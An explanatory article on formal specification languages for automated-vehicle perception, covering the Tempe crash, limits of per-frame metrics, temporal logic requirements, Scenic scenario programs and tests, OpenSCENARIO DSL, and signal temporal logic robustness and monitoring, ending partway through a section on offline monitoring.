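# Formal specification languages for perception and learned-component requirements

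## Perception requirements and what makes them hard to state

A formal specification language is a notation with exact semantics for writing down what a system must do, so that a program can check whether the system did it. Chip designers routinely simulate a circuit and check the run against assertions in temporal logic, which has operators for "always" and "eventually". Researchers are trying to do the same for perception modules, the sensors and software that turn raw data into objects, lanes and free space. That software usually contains neural networks, which makes its requirements hard to state. A network that finds pedestrians learns the task from labeled images, without anyone having to write down exactly what a pedestrian looks like.

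### From sensor data to tracked objects

A camera, a radar or a lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) produces a stream of time-stamped snapshots called frames. A detector finds the parts of a frame that probably contain an object and puts a bounding box around each one, which is a rectangle in the image or a cuboid in space. A classifier gives each box a class, such as car, cyclist or pedestrian, and a confidence between 0 and 1. Many networks do both at once. A tracker then links boxes across frames and gives each object an identity number, and the software estimates speed and heading from the linked positions. Other parts of the perception module output lane lines. A predictor uses all this to estimate where each object will go, and a planner chooses the vehicle's path.

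A perception system outputs a small record for each object in each frame. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from KITTI, a public collection of driving recordings, in which object 2 in the frame at 0.04 seconds is classified as a cyclist with probability 0.57. A time-stamped series of these records is called a trace, and a program evaluates a specification on it. The ground truth is what was actually in the scene, known from human labels, a simulator or better sensors.

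### The Tempe crash

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test vehicle under computer control struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found from the vehicle's logs that radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet (107 m) ahead. The system tracked her until the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian.

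| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | static |
| 4.2 | vehicle | static |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane next to the SUV |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and other | alternates between static and the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | static |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | static, partly in the SUV's path |
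| 1.2 | bicycle | in the SUV's lane, fully in its path |

The changes of class caused harm by disrupting path prediction. The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and a typical goal for its class (a vehicle in a lane travels along that lane). Whenever the class changed, the software discarded those positions. An object of class "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as static. It therefore predicted that a woman walking across the road would either stay still or move along the next lane, and until 1.5 seconds before impact neither prediction put her in the SUV's way. The software could use observed velocity to predict a crossing away from a crosswalk, but only for an object that it continually classified as a pedestrian.

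The software's prediction became correct 1.2 seconds before impact, when avoiding the pedestrian required harder braking than the software's limit of 7 m/s². The software then suppressed braking for one second, as designed, to verify the hazard or let the human operator take over. The SUV was still traveling at 39 mph just before it hit her.

Perception was one cause among several. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber later replayed the sensor data through its September 2018 software and reported that the new version correctly classified the pedestrian at about 88 m, 4.5 seconds before the original impact. This result comes from Uber's own simulation, and it does not isolate the effect of keeping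 the tracking history because the new version also differed in many other ways.

### What frame-by-frame accuracy misses

The usual score for a detector is average precision. It treats every frame as a separate image, compares the detector's boxes with the ground truth, and combines precision (the share of reported objects that are real) with recall (the share of real objects that the detector reports). The mean over all classes is called mAP. This kind of score would have counted the approach to the Tempe crash as a run of errors, since the class was wrong in every frame. But it would have scored a steady "vehicle" label the same as one that kept switching, even though the predictor handled those two cases very differently. A few bad seconds also have very little effect on an average over a large dataset.

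Mean average precision (mAP) does not depend on the order of a detector's errors. Mao, Yang and Dally (2019) point out in *A Delay Metric for Video Object Detection* that a detector which finds an object only in the later half of its frames gets the same mAP as one which finds it in every other frame. When they deleted the first five detections of each object from a detector's output, mAP fell only from 0.64 to 0.63, while the average delay before detection rose from 9.0 to 13.8 frames. Their delay metric also has to fix a false alarm rate, because a detector that puts boxes everywhere has no delay.

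Per-frame scores do not measure whether a perception system's output is stable over time. *WASABI* (2026) describes a program that stabilizes a vehicle's lane detections from frame to frame. Turning off its tracking raised the per-frame detection score from 0.412 to 0.422, because the full version does not report a new lane until it has matched it three times in a row. For traffic signs, *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) defines a separate consistency score for labels that flicker between frames, a failure that tests on single images do not reveal.

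These metrics are still averages, whereas each object either meets or violates a requirement. With the Tempe crash in mind, Hekmatnejad and colleagues propose requiring that a newly detected object get a class within one second and keep it until it disappears. In their KITTI example, an object's class changes from cyclist to pedestrian in the third frame, which violates the requirement. Whether Tempe also counts as a violation depends on how objects are numbered. The NTSB found that the software treated the woman as a new object after each change of class. If each new object gets a new identity number, every object in the trace keeps its class for as long as it exists, and a check for changes of class finds no violation.

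### A running example

The following requirement serves as the example from here on: "a pedestrian in the vehicle's path within 40 m is detected within 0.5 s and stays detected until she leaves the path". It sounds precise, and it has numbers in it. It still leaves most of its terms open:

- Who is a pedestrian? Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025), in *RE for AI in Practice*, interviewed people who write labeling instructions for driving data, and one source of errors was uncertainty over whether a construction worker counts. Whether an exact definition is possible at all is a separate problem.
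- The path may be the vehicle's lane, its planned trajectory, or the area where the two parties' predicted movements cross.
- The 40 m may come from the ground truth or from the module's own estimate. In the second case a pedestrian whom the module misses has no distance, and the requirement never applies to her.
- "Detected" may mean any box at her position, a box with the right class, or a box with the right class, enough confidence and an unchanged identity.
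- "Stays" may or may not tolerate a missed frame, or a parked van that hides her for a second. Hekmatnejad and colleagues suggest relaxing their own rule to four frames out of five.
- Nothing limits false alarms, names the weather and light in which the requirement applies, or says how often the module may fail.

The Tempe crash shows why these choices matter. Going by the logged speeds, the SUV came within 40 m of the woman about two seconds before impact. The module met the requirement if any tracked object counts as a detection, but failed it in every frame if the class has to be right. If "in the path" means in the SUV's lane, she entered it about 1.5 seconds before impact, so the half-second deadline expired 1.0 second before impact, when braking within the software's limit could no longer have avoided her.

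The numbers also depend on unstated assumptions. At 44 mph (19.7 m/s), the vehicle covers about 10 m in the half second allowed for detection, which leaves 30 m. Stopping at a constant 7 m/s² takes v²/2a, or about 28 m, so the requirement is just sufficient. But Uber's software also capped the rate at which braking could increase at 5 m/s³, and with that cap stopping takes about 41 m.

Fainekos, Yang and Deshmukh (2021) wrote in *Spatio-Temporal Logics for Analyzing and Querying Perception Systems* that carmakers and their suppliers had no clear or formal way to exchange perception requirements. Open questions included how many frames a misclassification may last and how long a module should keep tracking a hidden object.

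### Always, eventually and until

The words about time are the part of the requirement that logic handles best. Suppose a trace has five frames, a quarter of a second apart, and two predicates, that is, basic statements that are true or false at each moment:

| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time (s) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
| *p*: pedestrian in path within 40 m | true | true | true | true | false |
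| *d*: pedestrian detected | false | false | true | true | false |

"Always *d*", written G *d*, is true at a frame if *d* is true there and in every later frame. It is false at frame 1. "Eventually *d*", written F *d*, is true if *d* is true in the current frame or any later one. It is true at frame 1 because *d* is true at frame 3. Adding a time limit, as in "eventually *d* within 0.5 s", restricts this to frames 1 to 3, and the formula is still true. "*d* until not *p*", written *d* U ¬*p*, requires that *p* becomes false at some point and that *d* is true in every frame from the current one until then. It is false at frame 1 but true at frame 3, since detection lasts through frame 4 and the pedestrian has left by frame 5.

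Put together, the running requirement becomes

G ( *p* → F≤0.5 ( *d* U ¬*p* ) )

which reads: always, if a pedestrian is in the path, then within half a second there comes a moment from which she is detected until she has left. The five-frame trace satisfies it. If the detector loses her in frame 4, the formula fails at frame 1, because no moment in the first half second now starts an unbroken detection.

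Writing the formula also settles points that the English sentence left open, sometimes in ways nobody intended. A pedestrian who crosses the path in under half a second never needs to be detected. The standard "until" also requires the pedestrian to leave the path eventually, so the formula is false for a recording that ends with her still there, as a recording of a collision might, even if detection was perfect. A weaker "until" removes this requirement. When the scene contains two pedestrians, the formula does not tie the detection to the right one; logics over detected objects add variables for that purpose.

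### Where a specification can attach

A perception requirement can constrain the test conditions, such as a dark road, a speed of 45 mph, and a person entering from the left. The correct output must then be specified separately. A requirement can also constrain outputs over time, for example by requiring that an object keep its class. A program can check this rule without ground truth, but a module that labels a pedestrian as a vehicle throughout would still pass.

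To catch that error, the specification has to relate the output to something else. The running requirement relates the output to the world when it is read with ground-truth distances. Other requirements relate the output to the input, such as the requirement that a slight change to an image must not change the predicted class. A single run can show a violation for one fixed image, but checking the requirement for all images means comparing pairs of runs, so watching one drive is not enough.

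Finally, a specification can attach to the behavior of the whole vehicle. Seshia, Desai and colleagues, in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, a 2018 survey of the properties that researchers had formalized for neural networks, argue for starting there. Where a network imitates human perception, they consider a formal specification of its task "very hard, if not impossible" to write. The vehicle around it is an engineered system with a purpose that engineers can state. Their example is an automatic emergency brake:

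G ( vehicle moving → distance to obstacle > Δ )

The Tempe crash violates this formula for any Δ, and the formula requires no definition of a pedestrian. However, it does not specify what the team building the classifier must deliver. Seshia and colleagues had derived constraints on a network's inputs from a vehicle-level formula, but they say these only guide the search for failures and do not specify the network. The running requirement avoids their objection by taking "pedestrian" from the ground-truth labels, so it is only as exact as those labels. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) still calls writing formal specifications over learned representations an open challenge, citing the 2018 survey.

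### How industry writes these requirements now

In practice, engineers state perception requirements much less formally than they would in temporal logic. Saeeda, Rohacova and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten experts from a large carmaker, its suppliers and research for *Requirements Representations in Machine Learning-Based Automotive Perception Systems Development for Multi-party Collaboration*. They found requirements expressed as natural language, key performance indicators, and operational design domains, which describe the roads, weather and speeds in which a system is meant to work.

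In *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, Saeeda and Abraham (2026) studied how perception requirements become incomplete, ambiguous, inconsistent or outdated over time, a build-up they call requirements debt. Between March and June 2025, they interviewed 13 practitioners and 3 researchers, mostly from the Swedish car industry, for about an hour each. Two researchers coded the transcripts independently and grouped more than 800 passages into themes.

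The study's central finding is that teams retrain models and replace sensors faster than they revise documents, until the written requirement no longer matches what the system does. The study calls this semantic drift. New abilities such as trajectory forecasting bring expectations about timing and confidence that nobody writes down, so no test covers them. A new sensor changes range and resolution, and teams sometimes postpone recalibrating the software that combines the sensors. One machine-learning engineer described the main requirement as making sure that any regression is "justified by an improvement somewhere else that may be more important". A formula that must always hold does not allow this kind of trade-off.

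The study relies on what people said in interviews. It did not measure how much debt any project carries or what that debt costs, and it does not claim that its results generalize statistically. It also did not test whether formal languages would help. They would remove some of the ambiguity, but a formula containing 40 m and 0.5 s goes out of date with a new sensor, just as a sentence does.

An earlier study, *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues, 2023), suggests that the harder step is deriving the network's requirements from the vehicle's. It draws on interviews with 19 people at five companies. One said a typical top-level requirement is that the vehicle collide no more than once in a billion hours. Engineers then divide this requirement among the components, which was particularly difficult for the learned ones. Another participant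 asked whether 100% recall with only 50% precision would be good enough, and interviewees could not disclose the targets their companies use. Few worked examples are public. In *A Case Study on defining traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, Shahbeigi Roudposhti, Hawkins, Burton and three co-authors (2025) trace the hazards of a lane-centering function to requirements on its lane-detection model, and present this as the first detailed case study of its kind.

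## Scenario languages: stating the conditions a system must handle

The running requirement does not specify the streets, weather or traffic in which the module has to meet it. A document can list these conditions ("urban roads, day and night"), but a simulator cannot execute that description. A scenario language is a programming language for traffic situations. Each program defines a set of scenes, often with probabilities, and a tool generates as many concrete test cases from it as an engineer wants. *Scenic* (Fremont, Yue and colleagues, 2019) introduced a language of this kind for still scenes, and a journal article also titled *Scenic* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2022) extended it to moving agents.

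### Programs with random choices

Scenic is a probabilistic programming language, so an expression can stand for a random choice. `Range(10, 20)` draws a number uniformly from an interval, and `Uniform(a, b)` picks one of the listed values. One run of a program produces a scene (the position, size, heading and other properties of every object) and a policy, a function that chooses each agent's next action from the history so far. The simulator supplies the physics. The program as a whole defines a probability distribution over pairs of scene and policy.

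Authors place objects with phrases called specifiers, such as `left of spot by 0.5`. Specifiers can depend on one another. When a car stands 0.5 m left of the curb, the distance is measured to its right edge, so the position of its center depends on its width, which depends on the model of car. Scenic works out these dependencies and evaluates the specifiers in a suitable order. Any property the author leaves out takes a default value. For example, a bare `new Car` stands at a random point on the road and faces the direction of traffic.

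A `require` statement removes scenes from the distribution. If `x = Range(0, 1)`, adding `require x > 0.5` makes x uniform between 0.5 and 1. Scenic does this by rejection sampling. It draws a scene, checks every requirement, and starts again if one fails. Some requirements are built in, such as the rule that objects must not overlap.

A soft requirement, written `require[0.5]`, is enforced with probability 0.5, so the condition holds in at least half of the scenes. If 10% of scenes would satisfy the condition anyway, 55% of the output satisfies it, because the sampler enforces it in half of the scenes and a tenth of the other half satisfy it by chance. This works only if the sampler makes this random choice once for each output scene. If it chose again after every rejected draw, the share would be about 18%, because it would accept half of the failing scenes.

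Rejection sampling gives exactly the intended distribution, but it can be slow, and it never stops if no scene can satisfy the requirements. Scenic therefore prunes the space of possible scenes before drawing from it. A car that must fit on the road cannot have its center at the road's edge, so the sampler shrinks the region of possible centers. A car that must reach an intersection within *T* seconds, at a top speed of *S* meters per second, must start within *S* × *T* meters of it. Fremont and colleagues report that all reasonable programs they tried needed at most several hundred draws, or a few seconds, and that pruning could cut the number of draws by a factor of three or more.

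### Objects that hide other objects

Before version 3, Scenic treated the world as flat and every object as a box. It tested visibility by checking whether the corners of an object's box lay in the viewer's field of view, and ignored other objects blocking the view. A pedestrian behind a van therefore counted as visible, and users had to remove wrongly labeled images by hand.

Vin, Kashiwa and colleagues (2023), in *3D Environment Modeling for Falsification and Beyond with Scenic 3.0*, replaced the boxes with three-dimensional shapes and the corner test with ray tracing, which follows lines of sight from the viewer to find what they hit. They also let users write requirements in temporal logic. Version 2 had only "always" and "eventually", so requiring cars A and B to enter an intersection after car C took an eight-line hand-written monitor. Version 3 adds "until", which reduces this to one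 statement. In their driving example, buildings hide a car that is about to cross the test vehicle's path, and the line `require (not ego can see car) until distance to car < 75` keeps only the runs in which the car stays hidden until it is close.

### A worked program

The program below adapts that line to a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked car.

```
param map = localPath('town.xodr')
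model scenic.domains.driving.model

behavior StepOut(trigger, speed):
    while (distance from self to ego) > trigger:
        wait
    while True:
        take SetWalkingDirectionAction(self.heading), SetWalkingSpeedAction(speed)

ego = new Car with behavior FollowLaneBehavior()
spot = new OrientedPoint on visible ego.laneGroup.curb
parked = new Car left of spot by 0.25
walker = new Pedestrian ahead of parked by Range(0.5, 1.5),
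    facing 90 deg relative to parked.heading,
    with regionContainedIn None,
    with requireVisible False,
    with behavior StepOut(Range(10, 25), Range(1, 2))

require ego.laneGroup._shoulder != None
require (not ego can see walker) until (distance to walker) < 25
```

The first two lines load a map and a library of driving objects. `ego` is the test vehicle, which here follows its lane; in a real test the system's own planner would drive it. The program picks a random visible point on the curb, parks a car there, and places a pedestrian just beyond the car, facing the lane. (Turning her 90 degrees to the left assumes that traffic keeps to the right.) She waits until the test vehicle is within the trigger distance, then walks straight out. `regionContainedIn None` lets her stand off the sidewalk, and `requireVisible False` lets her start out of sight.

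The first `require` keeps only streets with a shoulder to park on. The second keeps only runs in which the pedestrian stays hidden until the vehicle is within 25 m. If her head shows above the roof of the parked car, she counts as visible and Scenic discards the run. With a low car and a tall pedestrian, Scenic may discard most runs, so a parked van would work better.

The program fixes the layout and the order of events. It randomizes the street, the place along the curb, the gap between the car and the pedestrian, the distance at which she starts to walk, and her speed. It does not specify the weather, the light or her clothing, so the simulator's library sets those. The Tempe crash happened at night, and an author who wanted night scenes would have to specify them.

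Nothing in the program refers to the detector's output. `can see` is a geometric test of whether a line of sight reaches the pedestrian, so the distribution of scenes is the same whether the module detects her at once, labels her a mailbox, or misses her completely. To judge the module, an engineer needs a separate formula, such as the running requirement, and a record of what the module reported. The simulator supplies her true position at every step, so software can determine without human labels whether she is in the path within 40 m.

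VerifAI, an open-source toolkit, combines a Scenic program with a temporal formula. It runs simulations, records which ones violate the formula, and can use the robustness degree, which measures how narrowly a run satisfied the formula, to steer later runs toward violations. Fremont and colleagues used it in the CARLA driving simulator to test an agent turning right while another car ran a red light. The formula required the two cars to stay more than 5 m apart. About 21% of 2,000 runs on one map and 17% of 2,000 on another violated it. However, the agent had no perception components, so these failures were in planning and control.

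### Experiments on a car detector

Fremont and colleagues tested perception separately, on SqueezeDet, a neural network that detects cars in images. They used Scenic to arrange scenes and the video game *Grand Theft Auto V* to render them. They first trained the network on 4,000 generated images containing one to four other cars. Its precision was 83.1% on a general test set, 85.7% on sunny noon scenes and 72.8% on rainy midnight scenes. Its recall hardly changed (92.6%, 94.3% and 92.8%). Rain and darkness thus increased false detections more than missed cars. This failure would not violate the running requirement, which does not limit false detections.

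They then tried to repair a known weakness in handling cars that partly hide one another. The baseline was 5,000 images from *Driving in the Matrix*, an existing dataset captured while the game's AI drove around at random. They replaced 250 of these images (5%) with Scenic images of overlapping cars and retrained the network. The scores below are percentages, averaged over eight training runs.

| Score | Trained on 5,000 dataset images | Trained on 4,750 dataset images and 250 from Scenic |
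| --- | --- | --- |
| Precision, ordinary scenes | 72.9 ± 3.7 | 73.1 ± 2.3 |
| Recall, ordinary scenes | 37.1 ± 2.1 | 37.0 ± 1.6 |
| Precision, overlapping cars | 62.8 ± 6.1 | 68.9 ± 3.2 |
| Recall, overlapping cars | 65.7 ± 4.0 | 67.3 ± 2.4 |

Precision on overlapping cars rose by six points without reducing performance on ordinary scenes. Recall rose by 1.6 points, which is less than the spread between training runs.

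The last experiment started from one image in which the network mistook one car for three. Fremont and colleagues wrote nine programs that each varied some features of the scene and held the rest fixed. The network's scores suggested that the error depended on the car's model, its angle and its closeness to the camera. Replacing a tenth of the original 4,000 training images with close-up cars raised precision on the general test set from 82.9% to 87.4%, while recall fell from 92.7% to 91.6%. Using cropped, flipped and blurred copies of the misread image instead lowered precision to 78.7%.

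These results are good evidence that scenario programs can help find and fix a weakness. But every test image came from the same game as the training images, and in the overlap experiment the same program generated both the added training images and the test set. The Scenic experiments did not test whether the gains carry over to real photographs, though this is plausible because earlier work found that networks trained only on images from this game can detect cars in real ones.

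### From the simulator to a test track

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Fremont, Kim and colleagues tested a Scenic program on a real vehicle as well as in simulation. In their scenario, a vehicle turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates, and walks on. The program varies when the pedestrian starts, how far they walk before stopping, and how long they hesitate. The team used a Lincoln sedan running Apollo 3.5, Baidu's open-source driving software, and a simulator with a detailed copy of the test site in Concord, California. The safety formula, G(distance > 2.5 m), required the centers of the vehicle and the pedestrian to always stay more than 2.5 m apart.

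VerifAI ran 1,294 simulated tests, of which 2% violated the formula. The team chose seven cases and ran them 23 times on the track with a pedestrian dummy on a motorized platform.

| Result in simulation | Cases | Track runs | Unsafe track runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5, including one collision |
| Safe by a small margin | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Clearly safe | 2 | 5 | 0 |

The simulator was clearly useful for choosing tests, since random choice would rarely have hit the dangerous 2%. Five out of eight is a very rough estimate of how often simulated failures recur on the track. The eight runs came from only two cases, and even if they were independent, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 24% to 91%. Individual runs also differed greatly from their simulations. In one case, the minimum distance was 5.85 m in simulation and 1.94 m in the first track run. In the other,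 it was 4.78 m in simulation and ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 m over five track runs.

Some of this variation came from the equipment, because a person had to start the dummy by hand when a timer ran out. To remove that source of error, the team measured what had happened in four track runs and simulated each run again five times. At their farthest apart, the simulated and real trajectories still differed by 5 to 11 units, where one unit is a meter of distance or a second of timing. Repeated simulations of the same run differed from each other by 1 to 4 units. Fremont and colleagues concluded that the simulator was not yet accurate enough to derive guarantees about the real vehicle.

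The study is less informative about the gap between simulated and real sensor data. It lists sparser simulated lidar points and artificial rendering among the possible causes of mismatch, but it compares the paths of the vehicle and the pedestrian, not the perception module's outputs. The team attributed the collision to perception because Apollo failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. They traced one other unsafe run to a wrong prediction and the remaining four to planning. Determining whether a simulated pedestrian is as hard to detect as a real one would require comparing the module's detections on matched simulated and real frames.

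### Describing the maneuver and leaving the rest to a solver

Scenic programs specify where to place objects and how agents behave. OpenSCENARIO DSL is more declarative. The author states the conditions a maneuver must satisfy, and a tool finds vehicle movements that satisfy them. The DSL can express checks and coverage metrics alongside the scenario, and ASAM, the industry standards association that maintains it, intends it for large-scale exploration that turns up "potential unknowns". ASAM released version 2.2.0 on March 19, 2026 (ASAM, 2026). It also maintains OpenSCENARIO XML, a separate format for exact, repeatable trajectories.

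For example, a user can specify an overtake without giving a trajectory, by stating that car 1 starts 10 to 20 m behind car 2 in the same lane, is then in the lane to car 2's left, then ahead of car 2, and finally in the same lane 5 to 10 m ahead. *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (Bartocci, Gambi and colleagues, 2026) gives exact semantics for part of the language. A scenario consists of driving segments with conditions at their start and end, which users can combine in sequence, in parallel or as alternatives. A trace satisfies "A then B" if it can be split into a part that satisfies A followed by a part that satisfies B. In this part of the language, a scenario denotes a set of traces, without the probabilities that Scenic attaches.

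RoadLogic is their open-source tool for producing such traces. It translates the scenario into an automaton, a machine whose states are the stages of the maneuver. A logic solver looks for a rough plan on a grid of one-meter cells, and a motion planner turns the plan into trajectories a car could drive. A monitor then rejects any simulated result that does not conform to the same automaton.

Bartocci and colleagues tried seven scenarios: following, changing lanes, avoiding an obstacle, and four versions of overtaking. All 70 basic runs, ten per scenario, conformed to the specification, and most finished within minutes. The runs were very similar because the solver tends to change only the last step of its previous plan. Randomly sampling the starting distances and other parameters gave much more variety over 50 attempts per scenario, but some attempts timed out or produced traces that did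 not conform. The scenarios involve only a few vehicles and no camera images, so they test driving but not perception.

One run met every written condition but was not an overtake. Car 1 moved left and drew ahead, and then car 2 changed into the left lane behind it. The author had assumed that car 2 would keep its lane but had not written this down, and two extra lines fix the problem. Of the seven scenarios, the overtake with a fixed lane for the lead car took the solver longest and often timed out when the parameters varied.

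### Is a scenario program a specification?

Fremont and colleagues describe a Scenic program as specifying the distribution of environments in which a system should work correctly with high probability. The program is a specification in the ordinary sense, because its semantics are exact and a tool can decide whether a given scene satisfies its hard requirements, but it specifies only the environment. A full requirement for a perception module would pair a program *S*, as the assumption, with a formula φ, as the demand on the module's output. It would require that when scenes come from *S*, the output satisfies φ with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the tolerated failure rate.

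One objection is that the assumption covers only what its author thought of. A program that places pedestrians only on sidewalks and crosswalks will never generate a woman pushing a bicycle across the road elsewhere, and no tool reports the omission. The author also chooses the probabilities. The 2% failure rate in the track study depends on drawing the pedestrian's delays uniformly from chosen ranges, so it does not estimate how often Apollo would fail on a real street.

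Defenders can reply that a program at least makes its omissions easy to see. Noticing that the pedestrian example contains no bicycles takes only a reading of its twenty lines, while checking a million images for them by eye is impractical. Random sampling also produces combinations that the author did not picture, as the false overtake shows, but it varies only what the program allows to vary.

Another reply is to take scenarios from real events instead of inventing them. In *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL*, Safa, Jiang and Zheng (2026) gave GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI language model from 2024, the written summaries and sketches of crashes from a US government database. The model fills in a fixed form with the weather, road, vehicles and traffic rules broken, then checks its answers against the report. A template turns the form into a Scenic program.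 On 50 crashes, the forms agreed with hand-written ones 99% of the time overall, with 100% agreement for weather and roads and 97% to 98% for the vehicles' behavior and the rules broken. The team generated 2,000 variants of each scenario they simulated. In a check of 20 samples, human assessors judged that most matched or nearly matched the original crash.

This reduces the dependence on imagination but does not remove it. The pipeline assumes a speed of about 10 m/s when a report gives none. When a report gives no direction, the pipeline has the other vehicle come from the opposite direction, because that is the riskiest case. The variants therefore reflect the template's ranges as much as the crash. The form's grammar has only two types of road user, car and truck, so it cannot represent the woman in Tempe. Crash reports also record the mistakes of human drivers, but a perception module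 may fail in situations that people handle easily. Engineers can also match scenario programs against recorded driving to find which real situations a program covers.

The other objection concerns realism. In a simulated test, the module only has to recognize the pedestrians that the simulator's `Pedestrian` class can draw. The same program can also be easy in one simulator and hard in another because of rendering differences that the language does not describe. Track tests are the natural answer, and the 2020 study shows that they can confirm simulated failures. However, they are not fully realistic either, since the study used a dummy as the pedestrian. They are also slow. About eight people needed half a day to set up one scenario and another half day for around 25 runs.

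## Signal temporal logic and its monitors

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a language for formulas that combine temporal operators with numerical thresholds, such as G(distance > 2.5 m), which Fremont and colleagues used to judge their track tests. Maler and Ničković introduced STL in *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals* (2004) for quantities that vary continuously, and its early uses were in circuit design. In *Monitoring Properties of Analog and Mixed-Signal Circuits*, for example, they require that a signal *x* always stay between −6 and 6, and that within 600 time units of a trigger it settle between −1 and 1 for at least 300 units. Many perception requirements have the same form, in which a condition must become true soon after some event and stay true.

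### Syntax and semantics

An STL formula refers to a fixed list of signals, such as the gap to the car ahead and the vehicle's speed, each of which has a value at every moment. A predicate compares a function of these values with a constant, as in "gap ≥ 5". Formulas have the grammar

φ ::= μ | ¬φ | φ₁ ∧ φ₂ | φ₁ U[a,b] φ₂

where μ is a predicate and [a,b] is a time interval counted from the current moment. The other operators are abbreviations. F[a,b] φ means "true U[a,b] φ", and G[a,b] φ means ¬F[a,b] ¬φ. An operator without an interval covers the rest of the trace.

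At each moment, each formula has a truth value and a robustness degree, ρ, which measures how far the trace is from changing that truth value.

| Formula | True at time *t* if | Robustness degree at time *t* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| f(x) ≥ c | f(x(t)) ≥ c | f(x(t)) − c |
| ¬φ | φ is false at *t* | −ρ(φ, t) |
| φ ∧ ψ | both are true at *t* | the smaller of ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t) |
| φ ∨ ψ | at least one is true at *t* | the larger of the two |
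| G[a,b] φ | φ is true at every moment from t+a to t+b | minimum of ρ(φ) over those moments |
| F[a,b] φ | φ is true at some moment from t+a to t+b | maximum of ρ(φ) over those moments |
| φ U[a,b] ψ | ψ is true at some t′ from t+a to t+b, and φ is true from *t* until t′ | maximum over t′ of the smaller of ρ(ψ, t′) and the minimum of ρ(φ) from *t* until t′ |

*Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals* (Fainekos and Pappas, 2009) developed this robustness measure for a closely related logic, and *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals* (Donzé and Maler, 2010) did so for real-valued signals. A positive number means the trace satisfies the formula, and a negative number means the trace violates it. Zero can mean either, because a gap of exactly 5 m gives zero for both "at least 5 m", which it satisfies, and "more than 5 m", which it violates.

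The computed robustness degree can understate the real margin. Fainekos and Pappas give the example of a signal that is constantly 0 and a formula requiring it always to lie between −1 and 2 or between −2 and 1. The signal would have to move by 2 to violate the formula, but the rules in the table give a robustness degree of 1. They therefore call the computed value an estimate and prove that its absolute value never exceeds the exact distance.

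### A worked example

Suppose a vehicle must always keep a gap of at least 5 m, and a trace has four frames, half a second apart. In the third frame, the perception module reports 6 m when the true gap is 4.5 m.

| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Minimum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True gap (m) | 9 | 7 | 4.5 | 6 | |
| True gap − 5 | 4 | 2 | −0.5 | 1 | **−0.5** |
| Reported gap (m) | 9 | 7 | 6 | 6 | |
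| Reported gap − 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | **+1** |

The true trace violates the formula by half a meter. A monitor in the vehicle, which has only the reported gaps, computes +1 and raises no alarm.

Nested operators produce nested minima and maxima. The formula G F[0,0.5] (gap ≥ 5) allows one bad frame, since it requires only that, at each frame, the gap be at least 5 m either then or half a second later. For the true gaps, the larger of each frame's margin and the next frame's is 4, 2, 1 and 1 (the last frame has no successor, so only its own margin counts). The minimum is +1, so the true trace satisfies this weaker requirement.

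### How much perception error a margin can absorb

A large enough robustness degree on the reported trace does guarantee something about the true one. Let x(t) be the true gap and y(t) the reported gap, and suppose that they never differ by more than *e*. If the robustness degree of "the gap is always at least 5 m" on the reported trace is greater than *e*, then at every moment

y(t) − 5 > e, and therefore x(t) ≥ y(t) − e > 5

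so the true trace satisfies the formula. The same argument works for any formula whose predicates compare the gap with a constant. An error of at most *e* changes each predicate's margin by at most *e*. Reversing a sign does not increase that change, and neither does taking a minimum or a maximum, so the robustness degree of the whole formula also changes by at most *e*. Fainekos and Pappas prove a general version for signals with any suitable measure of distance.

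The worked example does not satisfy the lemma's premise. Its error in the third frame is 1.5 m, so *e* must be at least 1.5, but the reported robustness degree is only 1. The lemma requires a bound on the error in the worst frame, so it is not enough that the average error over the four frames is less than 0.4 m, below the 1 m margin.

Using the lemma makes a monitor conservative. With *e* = 1.5 m, it can certify only traces in which the reported gap stays above 6.5 m. If the module reports gaps 1.5 m too short, the true gap has to stay above 8 m, so the monitor will fail to certify some safe drives.

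Several common perception failures do not fit a small *e*:

- If the module misses the car ahead completely, it has no gap to report. Software may fill in the sensor's maximum range, which makes the error tens of meters.
- A correct measurement that arrives 0.1 s late is 2 m too long if the vehicle is closing at 20 m/s.
- Time to collision is the gap divided by the closing speed. At a gap of 20 m, misjudging a closing speed of 2 m/s as 1 m/s changes it from 10 to 20 seconds, so a small speed error does not mean a small error in the predicate.

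A monitor can also miss a violation that begins and ends between two frames. Maler and Ničković handle this by assuming a limit on how fast the signal changes, and suggest adding safety margins to the predicates. If the gap changes at a rate of at most 20 m/s and frames are 0.1 s apart, the gap can fall at most 1 m below the lower of two neighboring measurements, so an extra meter of margin is enough.

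### Offline and online monitoring

An offline monitor evaluates a complete recording. Maler and Ničković's algorithm computes when each predicate is true, then combines the results operator by operator up to the whole formula. Because the recording already exists, engineers can replace the reported gaps with human labels or measurements from better sensors, and the monitor will then find the violation in the third frame.

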